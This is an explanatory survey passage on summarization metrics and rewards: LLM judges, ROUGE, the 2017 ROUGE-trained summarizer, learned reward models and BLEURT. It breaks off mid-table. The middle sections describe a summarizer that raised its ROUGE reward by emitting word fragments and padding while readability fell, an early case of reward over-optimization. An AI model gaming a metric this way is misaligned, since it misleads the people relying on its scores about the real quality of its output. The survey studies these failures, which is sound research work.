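UniEval beat ROUGE-1 on all four qualities. G-Eval beat it by a wide margin on three, with either model, but its correlation with fluency ratings was about zero. With Gemma, that correlation was 0.45 below the published value. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on all four qualities, so anyone who changes the model behind a judge has to check the judge against human ratings again.

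Herserant and Guigue could not exactly reproduce the published correlations even for ROUGE, which always gives the same score for the same texts and settings. For ROUGE-1, they came within 0.04 on each quality, but for ROUGE-2 on fluency they got 0.06 instead of 0.16. The results differed because the paper that first published these correlations, on a metric called BARTScore, does not specify whether it used all eleven of SummEval's references per article or how it combined the scores.

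The choice of judge also matters for summaries written by language models. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compares several judge models with human ratings of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, in six domains and two languages. GPT-4o was the most stable across domains and languages, but no judge was best on all three qualities, and the study advises against relying on a single model.

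Very small language models are not worth using as judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tests 16 small models as judges on SummEval and averages their correlations over the four qualities. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached a Spearman correlation of 0.29, LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion reached 0.08, and LLaMA 3.2 with 1 billion reached −0.01. ROUGE-1 averages 0.18 in Herserant and Guigue's table, which is higher than the two smaller LLaMA models, though the two studies may not have averaged over documents in the same way.

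## Training a summarizer directly on ROUGE: the 2017 experiment

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained the same neural summarizer in three ways: to imitate reference summaries, to maximize ROUGE, and to do both at once. The ROUGE-only model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but people rated its summaries as much less readable than the other two models'. The model trained to do both got the best ratings.

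### Why train on the metric

In imitation training, the summarizer predicts each word from the reference words before it, so the preceding words are always correct. When it writes on its own, it has to continue from its own words. After a mistake, it faces a situation that training never covered, and further mistakes become more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias.

Imitation also optimizes a different quantity from the one that researchers report. If $y^*$ is the reference summary of document $x$, imitation training minimizes

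$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1}, x).$$

This loss is low only if the model assigns high probability to the exact words of the reference in the same order. A good summary can arrange the same facts differently, and the number of acceptable versions grows with length. ROUGE allows for some of this variation because it counts shared words even if the sentences come in a different order.

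ROUGE cannot simply replace the imitation loss, because ordinary training depends on how the loss responds to a tiny change in the model. Such a change usually leaves the summary's wording, and therefore its ROUGE score, the same. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only requires scores for finished summaries.

In the 2017 experiment, the imitation model's training already partly addressed exposure bias. At each step, the model had a 25% chance of having to continue from its own previous word instead of the reference's. Any further gain from training on ROUGE may therefore come more from the change of objective than from reducing exposure bias.

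### The self-critical loss

Paulus and colleagues used a method that Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had developed at IBM for programs that describe pictures. One training step on an article works as follows:

1. The summarizer writes a summary $y^s$ by drawing each word at random according to its predicted probabilities.
2. It writes another summary $\hat{y}$ by always taking the most probable next word. This is the greedy summary.
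3. The training program computes the ROUGE-L score $r$ of both summaries against the reference.
4. It makes the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the greedy one, and less probable if it scored lower.

The loss that does this is

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x).$$

If the greedy summary has a ROUGE-L of 0.40 and the sampled one scores 0.45, the factor in front is −0.05, and minimizing the loss raises the probability of every word in the sample. If the sample scores 0.30 instead, the factor is +0.10, and training lowers those probabilities twice as strongly.

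Without the greedy score as a baseline, every sample with a ROUGE above zero would become more probable, and good samples would win out only because they get a bigger push. Subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of training on average. The probabilities of all possible summaries add up to 1, so for any number $b$ that does not depend on the sample,

$$\sum_y p(y)\, b\, \nabla \log p(y) = b\, \nabla \sum_y p(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

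But a good baseline does make training less noisy. Earlier methods trained an extra network to estimate the baseline, which using the greedy summary avoids. The greedy summary is also what the summarizer would currently produce in use, so training favors only samples that score higher than it. According to Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, the method became popular for training text generators on their evaluation metrics, although a different baseline later gave better results with no extra computation.

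The reward is a single number for the whole summary, and training applies it equally to every word. If a sample contains two good sentences and a meaningless fragment but still scores higher than the greedy summary, training makes the fragment more probable too.

### Adding imitation back in

Paulus and colleagues expected that a model could raise its ROUGE without becoming more readable or relevant. They reasoned that the imitation loss, which rewards predicting the next word of human-written text, could keep the language natural. Their mixed loss is

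$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

The imitation loss's weight of 0.0016 understates its influence, because the two losses are on different scales. If ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 and a sample beats the greedy summary by 0.05, the ROUGE term weights the log-probability gradient of each sampled word by about 0.05. The imitation term weights the gradient of each reference word by 0.0016, about 30 times less. But the ROUGE term changes sign from sample to sample, while the imitation term always moves the model toward fluent human text. It restrains the model much as the KL penalty does in later work, except that the KL penalty pulls toward the starting policy instead of the references.

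### ROUGE scores and human ratings

The ROUGE-only and mixed models started from the trained imitation model. To compare the three, Paulus and colleagues drew 100 random articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article). The workers saw the article, the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. The ROUGE scores in the table are F1 scores on the full test set.

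| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-L, the score used as the reward, by 3.6 points over imitation training. Readability fell by 2.6 points out of 10, and relevance fell by 0.8, although relevance is closer to what ROUGE is supposed to measure. A researcher choosing by ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L would have picked the model that people liked least. The mixed model had the highest ROUGE-2 score, but only by 0.07 points, and the ROUGE-only model still scored well above the imitation model.

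The paper's abstract obscures this conflict. It reports a ROUGE-1 of 41.16 for "our model", 5.7 points above the previous best, and adds that human evaluation shows higher-quality summaries. The ROUGE-only model achieved that score, but the good ratings were for the mixed model.

One test article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-only model's summary opens with two good sentences, then breaks into fragments ("Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps.") and ends in single words and stray full stops. It scores 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44.0 for the mixed model's summary and 41.6 for the imitation model's. The ROUGE-only model's most common fault was short, cut-off sentences toward the end of its summaries.

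In the reference summary for this article, Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The ROUGE-only summary contains most of these words, but splits them among the fragments "Button has out-qualified", "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg" and "Lewis Hamilton has". The first fragment names the wrong driver, but ROUGE-1 still counts the shared words as matches. A stray "And" near the end also matches a word in the reference.

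### How ROUGE can rise without better summaries

Adding text to a summary often raises its ROUGE score, even if the addition is useless to a reader. Let the summary have $C$ words, the reference $R$ words, and let $M$ of them match, so that F1 is $2M/(R+C)$. Adding $c$ words of which $m$ match raises F1 if

$$\frac{2(M+m)}{R+C+c} > \frac{2M}{R+C}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \frac{m}{c} > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

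When a summary's ROUGE-1 score is 0.40, adding words raises the score if more than 20% of them match the reference. For example, a 40-word summary that shares 18 words with a 50-word reference scores 0.40. Adding a five-word fragment with two matching words raises the score to 0.42, whether or not the fragment makes sense. Names from the article and common words such as "of" and "the" provide easy matches.

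The same inequality holds for word pairs, but ROUGE-2 scores are much lower, so a smaller share of matches is enough. At a ROUGE-2 of 0.16, adding text raises the score if more than 8% of the added word pairs match. This may explain why, when Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Length affects ROUGE in ordinary comparisons between systems too. In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) varied the length of summaries from four systems on CNN/DailyMail. F1 rose steeply with length and then slowly declined, and no system gained from going beyond 100 words. They also compared 16 systems whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words, mostly within the range where F1 rises. A program that picks sentences at random scores 24.5 on ROUGE-1 with 43-word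 summaries and 29.6 with 85-word ones. Length alone therefore adds about 5 points over this range, almost as much as the 5.7-point improvement that Paulus and colleagues report in their abstract. Their system was not among the 16, so this does not show that length produced their improvement.

To correct for length, Sun and colleagues divide a system's ROUGE score by the score of randomly selected sentences with the same average length. Lead-3 summaries average 85 words and score 40.1 on ROUGE-1, compared with 62 words and 39.2 for the best system of See and colleagues. After the correction, the neural system scores higher, with 1.40 against 1.35 for lead-3.

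Longer summaries can also be better for the reader, so a gain in ROUGE from length is not always spurious. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, people rated summaries made of an article's opening sentences. When the length limit rose from 50 to 110 words, the average informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a 7-point scale, even though the method of choosing what to include had not changed.

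Repetition is a less effective way to raise a ROUGE score, because a repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference. But it lowers the score only slightly. If the 40-word summary above repeated one of its ten-word sentences, its score would fall from 0.40 to 0.36, though a reader would see an obvious defect. The 2017 results cannot show how much repetition ROUGE training causes, because Paulus and colleagues prevented all three models from writing the same three-word sequence twice in a summary. They did this because the references almost never repeat such a sequence.

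### No natural stopping point

Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, shows that good summaries do not have the highest possible ROUGE, so a summarizer trained on ROUGE can keep exploiting these weaknesses without learning to write well. Her clearest evidence comes from the 2004 DUC data, which have four human-written summaries for each set of news articles. Scored against the other three, a human summary averages 39.9 on ROUGE-1 and 9.4 on ROUGE-2. Schluter then built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever source sentence most increased the overlap with the references. These scored 50.5 on ROUGE-1 when she optimized for ROUGE-1, and 19.6 on ROUGE-2 when she optimized for ROUGE-2.

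Schluter's program had access to the references, which a real summarizer doesn't have when it writes. But a summarizer gets rewards based on references during training, and these rewards keep rising well past the level of human writers. A perfect score isn't a usable goal either, because ROUGE averages the scores against each reference when there are several, and a summary could reach 100% only if they all contained exactly the same n-grams. Schluter also proves that finding the set of source sentences with the highest ROUGE is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In practice this doesn't stop a program from reaching high scores, because her simple procedure of choosing one sentence at a time scored about as well as an exact search.

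Participants in the DUC evaluations had already tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human summaries, but the human ratings had hardly improved. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) cites this finding from a 2008 study by John Conroy and Hoa Dang.

### What ROUGE contributed to the mixed model

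The mixed model beat the imitation model on all three ROUGE scores and both human ratings, so the ROUGE reward probably improved its summaries. The human gains were small, at 0.28 points for readability and 0.31 for relevance, and Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error. The raters were also crowd workers, whose ratings differed from experts' in SummEval, which is another reason to be careful with differences of this size. The evidence that ROUGE-only training harmed readability is much stronger, because the drop was about nine times as large as the mixed model's readability gain and is visible in the summaries themselves.

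Data from Chaganty and colleagues on a related task suggest why training on ROUGE can help when combined with an imitation term. They had people check 1,455 distinct answers that programs had given to questions about web texts. Of the answers with a ROUGE-L above 0.5, 94% were correct, compared with 71% of those below. High overlap was thus a fairly reliable sign of a good answer, although most low-scoring answers were also correct. None of these programs had trained on ROUGE, however, and a program that does can learn to produce overlap without the usual quality. The imitation term makes this harder by keeping the text close to normal writing.

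The mixed model's summaries still had some faults. Chaganty and colleagues also asked people to correct them, and one summary, about the television series *Mad Men*, was so garbled that correcting it meant rewriting almost all of it.

Over-optimization means pushing a score so far that the quality it stands for falls, and the ROUGE-only model is an early example in summarization. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that models trained on word-overlap metrics in this period commonly learned to write disfluent text with high scores, and that researchers responded by mixing in the imitation loss or designing additional rewards. Over-optimization can also happen without reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's researchers tested for it in 2020 using best-of-N with ROUGE.

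Several more ROUGE-trained summarizers followed in 2018. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) introduced one that selects important sentences and then rewrites them. By 2019, ROUGE was the most widely used reward for training summarizers with reinforcement learning, according to Böhm and colleagues, who retrained Chen and Bansal's system with a learned reward instead.

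## Replacing ROUGE with a reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm and colleagues trained a model to predict people's ratings of news summaries, then used its score instead of ROUGE as the reward for training one extractive and one abstractive summarizer. Readers rated the resulting summaries above those of ROUGE-trained systems, even though the new summaries had lower ROUGE scores. The tests were small (30 articles for the extractive summarizer and 20 for the abstractive one), and only the abstractive test compared two rewards within the same system. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tried the same idea with much more data and larger models.

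### What the raters judged

Chaganty and colleagues had collected the ratings to find out how much automatic metrics can reduce the cost of human evaluation. Crowd workers rated five summaries of each of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. One was the reference, two came from systems by See and colleagues, and two came from the imitation and mixed models of Paulus and colleagues. The workers rated fluency, lack of redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale, because they had disagreed more on a five-point scale. A worker who marked a summary down also had to correct it, which discouraged careless ratings.

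Böhm and colleagues used the overall rating, coded from −1 to 1 and averaged across workers. They report five workers per summary, although Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three. The data consist of 2,500 rated summaries, which the conclusion of the 2019 paper incorrectly describes as 2,500 ratings of 500 summaries.

Workers often disagreed about the same summary. For overall quality, the variance among workers rating one summary was as large as the variance among the summaries' true averages (0.28 in both cases). Even a metric that predicted the true averages perfectly would therefore fall short of a correlation of 1 with the collected ratings. With $n$ workers per summary, its Pearson correlation would be

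$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/n}},$$

which is 0.82 for two workers and 0.91 for five. Disagreement alone thus cannot explain correlations as low as those of ROUGE.

A more important limitation is that "overall quality" here means quality of writing. Chaganty and colleagues asked about language and left the choice of content to future work. *Unsupervised Reference-Free Summary Quality Evaluation via Contrastive Learning* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also classes all three ratings as linguistic. One system's summary of an article on the Nepal earthquake described rescuers pulling a 15-year-old from the rubble, and workers correcting it changed almost nothing. The reference gives the death toll, a survivor's condition and a helicopter evacuation. The two texts share few words, so ROUGE gives the summary a low score however well it reads.

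ROUGE therefore correlates poorly with these ratings partly because the two measure different things. It correlated much more strongly with the fact counts of Bhandari and colleagues.

### How often ROUGE picks a good summary

Training on a reward assumes that the highest-scoring summaries are good. To test this, Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was among the two best of the five for its article. Precision is the share of the summaries a metric selects that are good, and recall is the share of good summaries that the metric selects. The table shows some of the twelve metrics they tested, all of which need a reference. The last two turn the candidate and the reference into vectors and measure the angle between them.

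| Metric | Spearman correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 0.390 | 0.426 |
| METEOR | 0.305 | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| Cosine similarity, BERT vectors | 0.312 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| Cosine similarity, InferSent vectors | 0.329 | 0.417 | 0.460 |

No metric reached 0.5 on precision or recall. Precision below 0.5 means that most of the summaries given a high reward are not good. Recall below 0.5 means that most good summaries don't get a high reward, so training does little to make them more likely. Böhm and colleagues conclude that training a summarizer to raise its scores on these metrics can hardly lead to high-quality summaries.

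But 0.5 is an arbitrary standard, and a fairer one is what random picks would achieve. Recall is about 1.09 times precision for every metric in the table, which suggests that each metric picks the same number of summaries, presumably two per article. If so, there are about 1.8 good summaries per article, and two random picks would have a precision of about 0.37 and a recall of 0.40. ROUGE-1 is only about 0.03 better on each, so ROUGE looks worse as a reward against this estimate than against 0.5.

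ROUGE is especially poor at identifying the best summaries. Summaries with the highest possible rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as summaries that people liked less. Similarly, in Chaganty and colleagues' question-answering data, many correct answers had a low ROUGE-L score. A summarizer that already avoids the worst mistakes therefore learns little from a ROUGE reward.

The correlations in the table may even overstate how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings. One of the five summaries is the reference itself, which ROUGE always ranks first because it matches perfectly. This raises the correlation whenever people liked the reference too. On the 1,996 system summaries, which exclude the references, Wu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.195 between ROUGE-1 and overall quality, though their calculation may also differ from the table's in other ways.

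### A reward built on BERT

The learned reward starts with BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector of numbers. Böhm and colleagues computed one vector $e(x)$ for the article and another $e(y)$ for the summary. BERT can read at most 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer texts into overlapping windows. A small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units turns the two vectors into a score:

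$$r(x,y) = w^\top \max\big(0,\ W\,[e(x);\, e(y)] + b\big) + c.$$

Here $[e(x); e(y)]$ is the two vectors placed end to end, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Training adjusts only $W$, $b$, $w$ and $c$. Böhm and colleagues left BERT unchanged because they had few rated summaries and adjusting it over all the windows would have taken a lot of computing power.

They tested the reward by five-fold cross-validation. Each time, they trained on 64% of the data, used 16% to choose settings, and tested on a different fifth. They trained each version either by regression on the ratings or on pairs, using the preference loss described earlier. The precision and recall in the table are for the preference loss.

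| Reward model | Spearman, regression | Spearman, preference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on BERT vectors | 0.487 | 0.505 | 0.556 | 0.608 |
| Network on pooled word vectors | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.502 | 0.556 |
| Network on convolutional sentence vectors | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.481 | 0.524 |
| Similarity and redundancy, convolutional vectors | 0.340 | 0.396 | 0.499 | 0.549 |
| Similarity and redundancy, BERT vectors | 0.266 | 0.325 | 0.485 | 0.533 |

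The best model, which uses no reference summary, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.505, against 0.290 for ROUGE-1. Its precision and recall were about 0.2 above the estimated chance levels. The preference loss did slightly better than regression with every encoder, which Böhm and colleagues attribute to the loss training the model directly on the order of the summaries. With BERT, the gain was only 0.018, and they claim a statistically significant improvement only over the models without the BERT network and over the metrics that need references.

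The similarity-and-redundancy models in the last two rows score summaries more explicitly. They measure informativeness as the average similarity between each summary sentence and each article sentence, weighted 0.85, and subtract a penalty, weighted 0.15, for summary sentences that resemble each other. With BERT vectors, this design did much worse than the general network.

The large gain comes from training on people's ratings, not from BERT alone. Böhm and colleagues published further correlations with the same ratings alongside their code. Without training on ratings, the cosine similarity between the BERT vectors of article and summary has a Spearman correlation of only 0.132. MoverScore, a metric that appeared too late for the paper, reaches between 0.32 and 0.34, with or without a reference summary.

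Cross-validation shows that the reward works on held-out summaries, but it doesn't test the reward on other systems, because the same four systems and the human reference writers supplied both the training and the test data. A model can therefore score well partly by recognizing a weak system's style. One system, for example, wrote that a monkey "took a bottle of a water bottle" and then repeated "bottle" in almost every sentence. Chaganty and colleagues report that, in their experience, learned metrics have trouble with systems they weren't trained on.

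It is also doubtful how much the reward depends on the article. The instructions published with the code train a linear model, without the hidden layer. If this model takes the two vectors end to end, as the network in the paper does, its score is $r(x,y) = a \cdot e(x) + b \cdot e(y) + c$. For two summaries of the same article, the difference is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = b \cdot \big(e(y_1) - e(y_2)\big).$$

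The article term cancels, so the model would prefer the same summary regardless of the article's content. It could learn to recognize good writing, but not to judge whether a summary fits its article. The hidden layer removes this restriction, but ratings of language quality are poor training data for checking facts or judging importance.

The documentation gives a Spearman correlation of 0.583 for the released model. It does not specify whether the test summaries were separate from the training data, so the cross-validated 0.505 is the safer figure.

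### The extractive summarizer

For the extractive test, Böhm and colleagues used NeuralTD, which some of them had helped develop. It builds a summary by adding one sentence of the article at a time. A network $V$ estimates how good each possible next draft is, and the system adds sentence $s$ to the current draft $d$ with a probability proportional to $e^{V(d,s)}$. The system receives a reward only when the summary is complete, and training makes $V$ better at predicting that reward.

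NeuralTD trains anew on every article it summarizes. In effect, it searches for the set of sentences with the highest reward. ROUGE would be impractical as that reward, because a new article has no reference summary.

Böhm and colleagues also added a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that the system selected. They chose 0.5 after trying several values from 0.1 to 0.9 and checking the resulting summaries by hand. If the learned score keeps the scale of the preference loss, a lead of 0.5 points corresponds to a 62% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring summary, and a lead of 1.5 points, the full bonus, to an 82% chance.

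Five readers then rated summaries of 30 articles from 1 to 3 for containing the most important information and being concise. The summaries came from NeuralTD and two ROUGE-trained systems: Refresh and an extractive version of Chen and Bansal's system, ExtAbsRL, that skips the rewriting step. The ROUGE-1 scores are for the full test set, and the "best" column adds up to more than 100% because of ties.

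| System | ROUGE-1 | Average tokens | Rating | Rated best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD, learned reward and bonus | 39.6 | 85.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
| Refresh | 40.0 | 83.4 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| ExtAbsRL, extractive version | 41.5 | 94.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

The ratings put the systems in the opposite order from ROUGE-1. NeuralTD's lead over Refresh was statistically significant (p = 0.0088). Böhm and colleagues attribute the high ROUGE score of ExtAbsRL to its longer summaries. Four of its 30 summaries also contained redundant sentences, and readers rated those four only 1.2 on average. But redundancy explains little of the system's low rating, because leaving out those summaries would raise its average only from 1.66 to about 1.73.

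This is good evidence that a higher ROUGE score need not mean a better summary, but it only weakly supports the learned reward. The three systems differ in how they select sentences as well as in their rewards, and only NeuralTD received the bonus. On CNN/DailyMail, an article's first three sentences already make a strong summary, and NeuralTD's average length and ROUGE-1 score are close to those Sun and colleagues report for this lead-3 baseline (85 words and 40.1). NeuralTD may have mostly selected opening sentences, though these figures don't prove it.

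It would have helped if Böhm and colleagues had also asked readers to rate lead-3 summaries and had run NeuralTD with the bonus but without the learned reward. NeuralTD may have needed the bonus because the learned reward came from ratings of writing quality. Sentences copied from a news article are usually well written, so those ratings would provide little basis for choosing between them.

### The abstractive summarizer

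The second test used the complete ExtAbsRL system, in which an extractor selects sentences and a separate abstractor network rewrites them. Böhm and colleagues trained the extractor once with the original ROUGE reward and once with the learned reward. Both versions used the same abstractor, which had been trained on reference summaries.

The original reward compares each new sentence with the corresponding sentence of the reference by ROUGE-L. Sentences beyond the number in the reference earn nothing, and the finished summary earns its ROUGE-1 score. In the new version, the reward for a sentence is the learned score of the summary with it minus the score without it. If $d_t$ is the summary after $t$ sentences, these differences add up to

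$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r(x,d_t) - r(x,d_{t-1})\big] = r(x,d_T) - r(x,d_0).$$

The extractor's step rewards therefore add up to the score of the whole summary, however many steps it takes, ignoring any discounting of later rewards. As in the original, the extractor also receives a reward for the finished summary, now based on the learned score.

The new version also needed a length limit, so Böhm and colleagues made it stop adding sentences once a summary had 1.2 times as many tokens as the reference, which is about the length of the original system's summaries.

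Three readers rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. This time, they also considered grammar and whether the summary agreed with the article. The last column gives the share of articles on which each version got the higher rating.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Rating | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (original) | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
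| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The learned reward won on 15 articles, lost on three and tied on two. But ROUGE-1 fell by 1.7 points, more than three times the average gain reported for new systems on this dataset.

The difference in ratings is significant (p = 0.0057), but its size is uncertain. Among the 18 articles without a tie, the learned reward won 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 96%. That interval accounts only for the choice of articles, not for the choice of the three readers or for variation between training runs.

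The two versions also differ in how they apply the score. The ROUGE version scores most sentences one by one, so a repeated sentence can earn a reward again if it overlaps with the next reference sentence. The learned version scores the summary as a whole, which makes it easier to penalize repetition. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned version. Repetition cannot explain the whole result, since nine of the 15 wins would remain even if repetition had decided all six of those articles. A cleaner comparison would have used the same length limit and rewarded each sentence by how much it raised the ROUGE score of the whole summary.

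A better extractor cannot prevent errors by the abstractor. In one article, Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather was almost two hours late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Böhm and colleagues suggest that such errors may be one reason the abstractive summaries got lower ratings than the extractive ones.

They also argue that their approach needs little data, since it used 2,500 rated summaries, while the best supervised systems trained on about 287,000 articles with reference summaries. This claim is true of the reward and NeuralTD, but not of the complete abstractive system, because its abstractor was trained on references and its length limit depends on them.

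### Why a good reward can be a poor metric

Böhm and colleagues wanted a reward that picks out the best summaries for one task, and they left a general metric to future work. A later test shows how narrow the learned score was. *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020) applied it to summaries from the 2008 and 2009 TAC evaluations, each covering ten news articles. Gao had also worked on the learned reward. The table gives summary-level Spearman correlations with human scores of how much important content each summary contained.

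| Score | Needs a reference | TAC 2008 | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward of 2019 | No | −0.001 | 0.043 |
| Weighted word overlap with the articles | No | 0.330 | 0.395 |
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.632 | 0.692 |

The learned reward did no better than chance in 2008 and barely better in 2009. A simple comparison of the words in the summary and the articles, weighted by distinctiveness, did far better. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the change from one article to several. The change from ratings of language to ratings of content probably contributed too, and it favored ROUGE, which had four references per topic.

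A reward only has to work on the summaries that the summarizer writes during training, but these can differ considerably from the ones people rated. In the extractive test, the difference was large from the start, because none of the four rated systems was purely extractive. Böhm and colleagues did not update the reward with ratings of their new systems' summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues, working on learned rewards at the same time, did collect new choices from labelers as their summarizer changed, and retrained the reward model on them. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting summarizer 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original language model's output.

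Gao and colleagues tested the learned score only as a metric, and did not repeat the comparison between readers' ratings of ROUGE-trained and reward-trained summarizers. The closest parallel is *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019), which also replaced the ROUGE reward with a score fitted to human ratings. It used the readability and relevance ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected for their three models. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had Spearman correlations between 0.12 and 0.18 with these ratings.

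Their alternative tests whether a summary can answer questions about the article. A program hides a name in a sentence of the article, and a question-answering model tries to find the missing name in the summary. The probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over many such questions, had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance. Scialom and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum to the ratings:

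$$r = 0.86 \cdot \text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27 \cdot \text{confidence} + 0.64 \cdot \text{answer overlap}.$$

Confidence is the average probability just described, and answer overlap measures how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones. In the reported results, training with the question-answering rewards improved both human ratings and automatic scores over ROUGE-trained systems. This supports learning a reward from ratings, but not abandoning references, because the best combination found still included ROUGE-L.

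## BLEURT: a metric trained on human ratings that still needs a reference

BLEURT is a learned metric trained on human ratings, but it still scores a candidate text by comparing it with a reference. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) introduced it as an alternative to overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE.

Lists that sort metrics by how researchers built them can obscure BLEURT's need for a reference. For example, *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (Farea, Yang and colleagues, 2022) puts BLEURT in a "machine-trained" group with MaUde, which scores dialogue replies without a reference.

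Like ROUGE, BLEURT can't score summaries of a new article that has no reference, and it ignores the source document.

### Turning BERT into a metric

Sellam and colleagues started from BERT, the language model that Böhm and colleagues had also used. They give BERT the reference $x$ and the candidate $\tilde{x}$ together as one input. BERT returns a vector for every token, plus a vector $v$ for a marker at the start of the input, which can combine information from both texts. A linear layer turns $v$ into a predicted rating:

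$$\hat{y} = w \cdot v + b.$$

Regression on the human ratings trains $w$, $b$ and all of BERT's parameters. Because both texts pass through BERT together, BLEURT can compare them word by word. The network of Böhm and colleagues could not do this because it encoded the two texts as separate vectors.

The ratings came from WMT, a machine translation conference with a yearly competition for metrics. People rate translations of news sentences, and the metric that best predicts their ratings wins. For the 2017 competition, only 5,360 rated translations were available for training.

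A metric trained on so few examples may fail on new subjects or tasks, or when systems improve. Sellam and colleagues give the example of a metric trained on ratings from 2015 that can't distinguish the best systems of 2019. They therefore added a training stage before the one on human ratings, using millions of artificial sentence pairs that differ in many ways.

### The synthetic sentence pairs

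"BLEURT: Learning Robust Metrics for Text Generation" describes using three methods to make about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages.

- Mask-filling hides some of the words and has BERT fill the gaps. The result might be "The bridge collapsed in 1932 after eight years of work", which is fluent but false.
- Back-translation translates the sentence into another language and back into English. This might give "Work on the bridge took eight years and it opened in 1932". It mostly produces paraphrases, along with some realistic translation errors.
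- Word dropping removes words at random, which might leave "The bridge opened in 1932 after". It prepares BLEURT for systems that stop mid-sentence or write nothing at all.

ROUGE-1 gives the false sentence 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.73, so overlap alone would teach BLEURT the wrong order. Sellam and colleagues had no human ratings for these pairs. Instead, they trained BLEURT to predict several scores that a computer can calculate:

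| Signal | What BLEURT has to predict |
|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap in n-grams |
| ROUGE | Precision, recall and F1 |
| BERTScore | Precision, recall and F1 for matches between word vectors |
| Back-translation likelihood | How probable each sentence is as a back-translation of the other, through French and through German |
| Entailment | The probabilities that one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither |
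| Back-translation flag | Whether the pair came from back-translation or mask-filling |

The back-translation likelihood uses translation models to estimate whether two sentences mean the same thing. For an original $z$ and an altered version $\tilde{z}$ with $|\tilde{z}|$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{\log P(\tilde{z} \mid z)}{|\tilde{z}|}, \qquad P(\tilde{z} \mid z) \approx P_{\text{fr}\to\text{en}}(\tilde{z} \mid z^*_{\text{fr}}),$$

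where $z^*_{\text{fr}}$ is the most probable French translation of $z$. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities over all possible French sentences, which is infeasible. Dividing by the length keeps long sentences from scoring low merely because they contain more words.

The training loss is a weighted sum of the errors on all these predictions. After this stage, BLEURT trains on the human ratings as described above.

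### Agreement with ratings of translations

The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings of individual translations into English, averaged over seven source languages in each year. The BLEURT model for each year was trained on ratings from earlier competitions. RoBERTa is a later language model of the same type as BERT.

| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, by sentence | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
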